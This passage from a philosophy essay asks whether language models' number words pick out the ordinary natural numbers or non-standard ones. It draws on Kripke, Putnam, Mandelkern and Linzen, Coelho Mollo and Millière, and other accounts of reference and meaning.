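The features that researchers have found in language models would not separate ordinary numbers from non-standard ones anyway. In a non-standard model, the product c! of all the numbers from 1 to a non-standard number c is divisible by every ordinary number except 0, so 7 + c! leaves the same remainder as 7 whichever ordinary number we divide by. Periodic features alone would therefore not distinguish 7 + c! from 7, even if a network had one for every ordinary period. A measure of size would distinguish them, but if it had a highest value, it would give 7 + c! the same value as all sufficiently large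 ordinary numbers.

Looking inside the network could, however, support one step in Halbach and Horsten's argument. Finding an adding procedure there would be much better evidence that Tally uses one than correct answers or a plausible explanation would be. But it wouldn't show that the procedure covers everything Tally calls a number, which the argument also requires. Tally would go through the same steps whether or not "every number" also covered things that no numeral names.

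## Can a language model's number words take their meaning from human speakers?

We could not tell from looking inside Tally whether its "every number" also covers elements that no numeral names. But we rarely settle what people mean by looking inside them either. Most of us know very little about uranium, yet we can talk about it because other people used the word before we did. Number words were also in use before Tally learned them. We have said that Tally learned from worked sums and written proofs, but not who wrote them. If people did, Tally's number words might mean whatever those people's words meant.

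### Names that pass from one speaker to the next

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to often depends on its history and not on what the speaker knows. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a student called Luke. All he knows of Giuseppe Peano, the namesake of Peano arithmetic, comes from one sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, although his belief fits Gödel. On Kripke's account, this is because Luke got the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano.

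Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids the speakers had been dealing with. Putnam also pointed out that speakers rely on experts, which philosophers call deference. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm", because she uses the word for whatever tree experts use it for.

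Many people doubt that a language model's words refer to anything, since it receives only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have a history. Luke, in their example, has read an article and writes a sentence about Peano. If ants left a trail in the shape of the same sentence by chance, the trail wouldn't refer to Peano. A language model that has read the article and produces the sentence seems closer to Luke than to the ants. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learned to exchange text messages through a screen. Most of us would say that Izzy can talk about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that language models' words refer. They think it depends on whether the system belongs to a community whose use of a word traces back to its referent, not on whether the system has seen or touched anything.

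If they are right and Ledger learned its number words from human text, it may, like Luke, have a false belief about the numbers the rest of us mean. Ledger is the network that accepts PA and the false sentence "PA is inconsistent", and we couldn't tell from its sentences whether it was wrong about the ordinary numbers or right about non-standard ones. In the same way, a network's wrong 31-digit sum would be a mistake about addition, provided that people mean addition by "plus". And a two-year-old who hands over a random pile of cars when asked for five may still mean five, if she uses the word for whatever adults use it for.

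### Whether the system has to intend anything

Kripke required more than a causal connection. He held that someone who learns a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from (quoted in Ostertag 2025, *Language Models and Externalism*). Someone who hears of the mathematician Peano and then names her cat "Peano" does not meet this requirement, even though she got the name from talk about him.

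Mandelkern and Linzen reject demanding versions of this requirement, because children use words successfully without thinking about reference or communities. A more modest version requires only an implicit sense of belonging to a community and an intention to use words as it does. They leave open whether language models meet even this condition, but warn against holding the models to a higher standard than children. Ostertag accepts that language models' words could in principle refer if the models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require them, but he doubts that either is the case. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that reference doesn't require such intentions, so a language model could inherit reference in training even without mental states.

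*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training doesn't pass names on in the way Kripke describes. Training uses texts only as data about which words tend to follow which, much as we might go through philosophy books to count how often "and" occurs. What the philosophers meant makes no difference to the count. The paper relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, but Claude's false account of how it adds shows how unreliable such descriptions can be. The comparison with counting also seems too simple, because training changes how the network later uses the words, while counting "and" has no such effect. A similarly deflating description fits the brain. The blogger anotherpanacea points out in *Denotation Without Answerability* that a description of firing neurons contains no intentions, yet people have them.

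Behaviour could give some evidence of deference. If a system uses "prime" wrongly, and changes its use when we tell it how mathematicians define the word, it seems to treat other speakers as an authority on its meaning. But it might just agree with anyone who corrects it. We could check by telling it, falsely, that mathematicians count 9 as prime and seeing whether it agrees.

### A chain with no contact at its start

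Koch's claim covers proper names and what he calls paradigm terms, which include words for kinds of thing. These words fit the idea of a causal chain that starts with an encounter, since someone once named the baby Peano and people had water in front of them. But numbers cause nothing, so no causal chain could start from the number 7. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks Koch's appeal to causal chains is needlessly controversial even for names. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, defends the appeal to causal chains against Green's alternative, which draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin.

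A chain of speakers can still pass on a meaning that words acquired in some other way. People used number words to count, calculate and prove things, and later speakers could take over whatever the words had come to mean. But the chain explains only how the meaning spreads, not how anyone first singled out the ordinary numbers.

In his main objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag argues that an account of why "water" refers to H₂O must also explain why it doesn't refer to something else. The history of the word explains why it doesn't refer to XYZ, since there was no XYZ here. But it doesn't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen, because wherever people have used the word for H₂O, there was oxygen too.

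Number words raise the same difficulty. A non-standard model, M, begins with the ordinary numbers and then adds others. Every flock anyone has counted and every sum anyone has worked out involves only the ordinary numbers, so the history of our number words fits M as well as it fits the standard model.

Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could settle what speakers mean by "water", and replies that even chemists apply the word to different mixtures for different purposes. Deference to mathematicians seems more promising for number words, because mathematicians know about non-standard models and say they don't mean those. A child or a network with no opinion about c could therefore defer to them. But the sceptic Thoralf would ask what mathematicians mean by "standard", and they have nobody else to defer to.

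### What training selects for

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the connection with the world in a network's internal states. They think a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, and if it has persisted because carrying this information was useful. The connection between the state and the thing may be long and indirect. The second condition makes error possible. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a heart that stops pumping is failing at its function. Similarly, a state with the function of tracking something can misrepresent it.

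Language models learn from text that people wrote while dealing with the world. Developers often train them further to give the answers that human judges prefer, and if judges prefer true answers, this training strengthens the states that lead to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough, especially in domains with strict rules. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from game records, without being told the rules. Its internal state recorded which squares held the current player's pieces, which held the opponent's and which were empty. When researchers changed the owner of a piece in this record, the network's predictions changed to match.

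Arithmetic has strict rules too, but the first condition is hard to apply to it. Smoke gives us information about fire because there might have been no fire, but 6 + 8 has to be 14. A state that varies with the sum therefore gives us information about which question someone asked rather than about the numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences we draw with them. They expect few words to qualify, but number words might be among them.

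The second condition is more helpful. If training kept a process because it gave correct sums, a wrong sum is a failure of that process, even if the network is disposed to give it. This would answer Kripke's objection that dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. But training can reward success only on the sums it contains, and a process that fails on longer sums may do just as well on those.

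Coelho Mollo and Millière treat theories of representation as scientific explanations, so they think traditional worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided. This is reasonable when we choose between addition and quus, which make different predictions. But none of Tally's successes or failures depends on whether its numbers include c, so a scientist would have no use for either answer.

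An untrained network that by chance had exactly the same parameters as Tally would give the same answers by the same steps. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would still represent nothing, because they have no history. If they are right, a system's behaviour and inner workings cannot show that its words refer to anything unless we also know how it was made.

### What the designers had in mind

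*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to designers' intentions instead of chains of use. A thermostat has no intentions, but when it displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", it displays a truth because its makers designed it to do so. When a bank's computer writes to "Samuel" at an e-mail account shared by a father and son of that name, the message is about specifically one of them, even if no employee was thinking of either. ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers, so on this view its answers can be true or false even if training breaks Kripke's chain of use.

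This proposal seems to suit numerals that nobody has used before. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note that a very precise thermometer can report a temperature nobody has thought about, because its maker intended any reading to count as a temperature. Tally's designers might likewise have intended every numeral it returns to stand for a number. But Lederman and Mahowald doubt that designers' intentions explain enough. One team might build a language model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything.

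Designers also have to rely on the meaning of their own words. If they intend Tally to talk about "the natural numbers", their intention excludes c only if c is not among the things they mean by that phrase.

### Numerals nobody has written before

Lederman and Mahowald also examine the view that language models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or intentions of their own. If a faulty photocopier copies a page of a biography by accident, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative reference, because it depends on what the original refers to.

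Language models also write new sentences, so the library view has to explain more than copying. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that takes a sentence and replaces one name with another. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because its words and structure come from human text. A program that picked words at random might by luck produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but they think this string wouldn't mean anything as a whole. They argue that language models are more like the first program, because whether their output is intelligible depends on whether their training text was.

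When a network returns a 35-digit numeral, probably nobody has written that numeral before. Its digits and the way of combining them come from human text, so the library view seems to cover it. But intelligibility is too easy a test for numerals. Almost any string of digits is a numeral, so a program that picked digits at random would pass. We would also want the network to be sensitive to place value, for example when it compares two long numerals to find the larger.

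New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to invent a name for a historical figure and describe that person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a part in the Reign of Terror and was executed. The description seems to be of Robespierre, and presumably no text had used the name for him before. They think the simplest explanation is that the system intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. If that is right, language models may also have the kind of intention that Kripke required.

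Arithmetic gives weaker evidence for this. When a system writes "let p be the smallest prime above a million", the definition settles what p refers to if its words have their usual meaning. The library view can explain that without supposing the system intends anything.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that words can be meaningful without a connection to objects. They think meaning comes from conceptual role, the way a system's internal states relate to one another. We would have to study these relations to find out what a language model means, because we can't work this out from its training data and design. On this view, the accidental duplicate of Tally would mean whatever Tally means.

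Twin Earth is a standard objection to the view that a word's role in inference gives it its meaning, because people there draw the same inferences about "water" but refer to something else. A similar example is hard to construct for number words. Suppose that people on Twin Earth count and reason just as we do, but their numbers include c. Their "water" refers to XYZ because their rivers contain XYZ, but nothing in their surroundings could make their numbers different from ours, except perhaps time or some other physical series, as Hartry Field suggested. A role in inference may therefore be all that anyone's number words have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists "prime number", with "justice" and "quark", among concepts that people don't base directly on perception, and adds that the relations that give such words meaning are what a system can learn from text.

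This suits structuralists about arithmetic, but a role made up of accepted sentences and the inferences between them also fits M. To exclude M, the role would have to include something more, such as an open-ended commitment to induction, which is as hard to establish for a person as for a machine.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) combines role with history and allows reference to take different forms. Rhee argues that reference is more like a profile, made up of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes, than a single hook between a word and an object. On this view, people build their profiles partly from their own experience, while a language model can have at most a derivative kind of reference, which comes from traces of human practice in text and takes the form of numerical relations inside the network.

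The idea seems to work better for number words than for names. The profile of "twelve" might include coming after eleven, being divisible by three and being the number of months in a year. A language model can learn all of this from ordinary text, whereas Tally has no words for months, so its profile contains less. But a fuller profile doesn't help to exclude M, because everything in it concerns ordinary numbers, which M also contains.

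The contents of a network's internal states might also differ from what its words mean to us. In a blog post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that these contents may be partly or wholly "alien" and not match human concepts. The neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that track remainders may be an example, since none of them stands for a particular number. "Seven" might then take its ordinary meaning from human speakers even if no single state inside the network represents seven.

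### No more definite than the original

Suppose Tally's number words take their meaning from people. Then Tally means the ordinary numbers if people do, but if nothing settles which structure people mean, nothing settles it for Tally either, because a borrowed word can't be more definite than the original. Tally's words could be less definite than people's, since Mandelkern and Linzen consider the possibility that a language model belongs to many speech communities at once, which might leave the reference of its words indeterminate. They add that the same probably applies to people, on a smaller scale.

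People borrow their number words too. Each of us learned them from other people, who had learned them the same way, and none of them had ever observed a number. If someone claims to mean the ordinary numbers because she learned the words from mathematicians, the same reason may apply to a system trained on mathematicians' writing. To show that people are better able to exclude non-standard models, we would have to point to something besides borrowing. Counting objects might be one candidate, but if counting fixed the meaning of the original words, anyone who borrowed them would inherit that meaning, whether or not they could count.

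If Tally borrowed its number words from us, we could also extend to Tally the argument that doubt about our own number words defeats itself. We could say that Tally means the ordinary numbers if we knew that it got its words from us in the right way, even if we didn't know what makes our words refer to those numbers. In the same way, we can say that Luke means Peano without knowing how Peano got his name. We would then need evidence about where Tally's training examples came from and how training used them, and we could learn little about either from Tally's answers.

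### Learning from one's own proofs

Suppose instead that Tally's developers gave it only the axioms of PA, in formal symbols, and a program that checks proofs. Tally writes its own proofs and trains on those that pass. It has never seen a text about numbers or a sum that a person worked out.

This version of Tally has some connection with human speakers, since people chose its axioms and symbols. Luke needed only one sentence to start talking about Peano, but he already spoke a language and understood "Peano" as a name that other people used. This Tally encounters "+" only as a mark in strings that it has to transform, and has no other speakers whose use it could intend to follow. Its designers may intend "+" to mean addition, but logicians also use these axioms to study non-standard models, and a team doing that might set up exactly the same training.

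Training with a proof checker doesn't help either, because it keeps whatever produces proofs that the checker accepts, and these are equally valid whether or not the numbers include c. But when people judge a language model's answers for accuracy, a mathematician who means the ordinary numbers will mark "PA is inconsistent" as false.

Where a system learned its number words affects what we should conclude if it adopted "PA is inconsistent" as an extra axiom. If Ledger learned them from human text, we can call the axiom a mistake because Ledger is using our words. We have much less reason to call it a mistake if the system learned from its own proofs. We could still choose to read its symbols as ours, perhaps because that is more useful, but its history would do little to support that choice.

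Other cases fall in between, such as a system that learns from human text first and then trains mostly on its own proofs. Its word "number" would come from us, but the more its use of the word changed without anyone correcting it, the harder it would be to say that it was still using our word.
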